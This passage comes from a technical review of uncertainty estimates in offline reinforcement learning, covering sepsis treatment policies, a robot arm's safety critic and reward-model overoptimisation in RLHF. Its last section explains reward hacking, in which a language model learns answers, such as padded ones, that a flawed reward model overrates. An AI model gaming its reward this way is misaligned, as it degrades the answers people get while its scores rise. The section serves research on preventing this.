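Unweighted estimates of the policy's value varied by many times the possible range of −100 to 100. A learned model of the patients gave a steadier value of about 70, which was far too optimistic. With the discount factor of 0.95, saving every patient would be worth only about 51, so reaching 70 would also require stays about half as long. A weighted doubly robust estimate rated the learned policy higher than the doctors, but it relied on the same optimistic model. The advantage disappeared when Gottesman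 and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without the model.

Hidden confounders are harder to deal with, because no statistical test can establish that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test by Oberst and Sontag in a sepsis simulator, where they could run a new policy to see how well it worked. The policy performed poorly, but weighted importance sampling and a learned model both overrated it, as did a method that estimates what would have happened to the same patients under other treatments.

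### Newer sepsis studies with intervals

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study). Each hour, their policy decides only whether to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, who are already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on another 628 patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 others.

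The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients at the other hospitals, while their doctors started it in 31%. Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's reward at 31 points above the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). Patients whose treatment matched the policy also had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Both intervals exclude no difference, which might persuade a hospital to adopt the policy, but they account for sampling error, not hidden confounding. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both treatment and death at a risk ratio of only 1.46. The choice of antibiotics, which OVISS did not record, is one candidate.

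The 31-point difference is also hard to convert into a number of lives saved. The reward subtracts 20 for a death but adds 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose falls, so 21 reductions would outweigh a death, ignoring discounting. Murray and colleagues cite pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-like drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Better timing might produce a larger benefit than those trials found, but OVISS has not tested its policy on new patients.

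OVISS uses uncertainty only to evaluate a finished policy, whereas R-LLMC, a system by Pei and colleagues, also uses it to choose each treatment. A language model trained to imitate doctors samples eight candidate treatments, and a separate set of Q-functions gives two value estimates for each. R-LLMC discards any candidate whose two estimates differ by more than they do in 75% of recorded decisions, then picks the remaining candidate whose lower estimate is highest. If all eight candidates exceed that limit, it chooses among all of them, so it never abstains.

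Pei and colleagues trained R-LLMC on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients and evaluated it on 500 others. Survival is worth 1 and death −1, before discounting.

| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Language model imitating doctors | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| Best of eight, no limit on disagreement | 1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) | 0.678 |
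| Best of eight, with the limit (R-LLMC) | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

The doubly robust estimate of R-LLMC's gain over the doctors is 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. However, the effective sample size is only 1.9 patients out of 500, and a single patient carries two thirds of the final weight. The interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients, so it doesn't account for how the estimate would change if a different few patients were heavily weighted. The second row is another reason to distrust these estimates. Its policy imitates the doctors and should be worth about as much as they are, but its doubly robust value is far lower, with an interval that extends above 1, the highest possible value.

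The limit on disagreement brought the estimate back below 1 and narrowed the interval, but it barely changed the fitted Q-evaluation estimate. When a small numerical network replaced the language model, adding the limit lowered that estimate from 0.769 to 0.711. Pei and colleagues describe the limit as a cautious option and do not claim that it improves treatment.

They also tested R-LLMC on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, after refitting the Q-functions there. This time they blended each policy with the doctors' usual choices to keep a few patients from dominating the estimate. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. A hospital that changes its practice only when the whole interval is above zero would adopt R-LLMC based on the first result but not the second. The second result probably better reflects how much the data can establish, although blending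 also shrinks any real gain.

An interval can also depend on what the analyst assumes about the records. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares three rules for MIMIC-III sepsis patients: always give intravenous treatment, never give it, or give it only above a certain level of organ failure. With a standard method, the three intervals overlap substantially. A method that allows for hidden treatment actions gives the first rule a value of 62.1 (lower is better), with an interval from 60.2 to 64.0 that does not overlap with the other two. This would settle the choice if the method's assumptions hold, but the records do not include the rules' true values to check the result against.

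Mandyam and colleagues partially checked intervals against real patients, using records of potassium treatment. They used patients on lower doses as the dataset and patients on higher doses to represent the target policy, so the target policy's results were already on record. The check is only partial because doctors decided who received the higher doses, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

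### A robot that hands over control when unsure

Mistakes are easier to count in robotics than in medicine. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested an uncertainty estimate while a robot arm learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it in. The arm had to avoid using too much force or entering forbidden areas around a computer's motherboard.

Before the arm takes an action, a network called the *safety critic* estimates the risk of a violation, either immediately or later. It learns from a temporal-difference target:

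y = c + (1 − c)γQ_risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if a violation has just occurred and 0 otherwise. The critic is an evidential network that computes epistemic uncertainty as β/(ν(α − 1)), like the one by Stutts and colleagues. Its predicted mean m is on a log-odds scale, which gives

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

For the USB task, a recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. Suppose m = −1, α = 2 and β = 1. The risk is then 0.27, which is below its threshold. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over. If ν is 4, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the arm continues the task. The recovery policy learned from 200 human demonstrations of moving the arm away from risky situations. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

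To check whether the uncertainty reflects the amount of data, the researchers collected 200 trajectories from one region where USB insertion often fails. They trained the critic on 20, 100 and all 200 of them, and tested it on the same 50 held-out trajectories each time. The uncertainty fell as the training set grew. This is encouraging, since some evidential methods converge to an uncertainty that does not depend on the sample size. But the critic's training also penalises confidence where its predictions are poor, so the fall may partly reflect better predictions.

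It matters more whether intervening on uncertainty prevented accidents. The next table compares a version that intervenes on risk alone with one that intervenes on either risk or uncertainty. In one simulated task, a robot pulls the middle block from a stack, and in the other it fits a nut onto a peg. Unsafe events are counted over all of training, and success rates are for the final policy.

| Task | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, both signals | Success, risk only | Success, both signals |
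|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (simulated) | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
| Nut (simulated) | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |
| USB (real robot) | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |

With no recovery policy, the USB task had 56 unsafe events and a success rate of 71%. Intervening based on risk alone therefore prevented many unsafe events but did not improve the final policy, while intervening based on both risk and uncertainty improved both. The USB figures are averages over three training sessions of three hours each. The difference in unsafe events is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

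Uncertainty was less useful by itself. The three tasks had 626 unsafe events with risk alone and 479 with both signals. Shithil and Liu report that using both signals reduced unsafe events by 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone, which implies about 695 events without the risk signal. Combining the signals makes sense because an action that has often caused accidents can have low uncertainty but high risk, while an unfamiliar action may have a low estimated risk only because the critic was not trained on examples of it failing.

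A second trigger also makes the recovery policy easier to set off, as a lower risk threshold would. Comparing the two versions at the same rate of intervention would show how much of the benefit comes from the uncertainty estimate itself.

The critic still missed many failures under unfamiliar conditions. With distracting objects and rearranged cables in the USB task, it detected 57% of unsafe attempts and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones, while an ensemble detected 43% and wrongly flagged 15%. The critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2, but the difference hardly matters for an arm that acts ten times a second. Shithil and Liu did not connect the ensemble to the recovery policy. If they had, it might also have prevented many of the accidents.

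### Reward models and overoptimisation

Many language models learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

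The language model can generate any number of new answers, but the human comparisons cover only a small share of them. Training therefore favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as an offline learner favours actions whose values it overestimates. The result is *overoptimisation*, also called reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

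In 2023, Coste and co-authors tried to prevent overoptimisation with ensembles of reward models. They trained the language model on either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both approaches reduced overoptimisation in their experiments, which used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Eisenstein and co-authors reported the same year that ensembles helped but did not eliminate the problem, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

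A penalty for disagreement within an ensemble can't correct an error that all its models share. Suppose three reward models have all learned to score long answers too highly. They give a good short answer scores of 5.0, 5.2 and 4.9, and a padded answer 6.1, 6.0 and 6.2. The padded answer wins even under the most cautious rule, which compares the lowest scores, because its lowest is 6.0 and the short answer's is 4.9.

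Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Conformal prediction calibrates the range on held-out data. Their method, UARM, modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

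A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8 and a padded one 20, and the group of four has a mean of 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66, so training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the padded one.

UARM reduces the influence of uncertain scores in three steps:

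1. Convert the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance.
2. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. The remainder, S, is an estimate of the real variation in quality.
3. Multiply each answer's advantage by S/(S + its own noise variance), and use √S in place of σ.

Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 144 and the other three have 1 each. The padded answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.20. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, because μ is still the plain average, which includes the inflated score of 20. With UARM, training would therefore no longer strongly encourage the padded answer, but it would discourage the good one even more.

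The conversion in step 1 also seems too cautious. It divides the full width of the interval by the normal quantile, but dividing half the width would give the standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, this makes the noise variance four times too large.

Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets of human or AI ratings. For each method, they kept the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the predicted scores. With a good uncertainty estimate, the answers kept should be the easiest to score.

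| Dataset | Random half | Ensemble | Best earlier method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on the first two. These figures also depend on how accurate each method's predictions are, so they do not measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates alone.

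Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments test only predictions of existing ratings. They leave evaluating language models trained with UARM to future work, so the paper adds no direct evidence that penalising uncertainty reduces overoptimisation.

Training is also likely to be a harder test for UARM. The width of its intervals mostly reflects uncertainty due to chance, measured by how much ratings vary among similar answers. An unusual answer can therefore get a narrow interval around the wrong score if the reward model scores it as if it were a familiar kind. The calibration data also come from the same source as the training data, and Pan and colleagues warn that the intervals may become less reliable as the language model's answers become less like those data.
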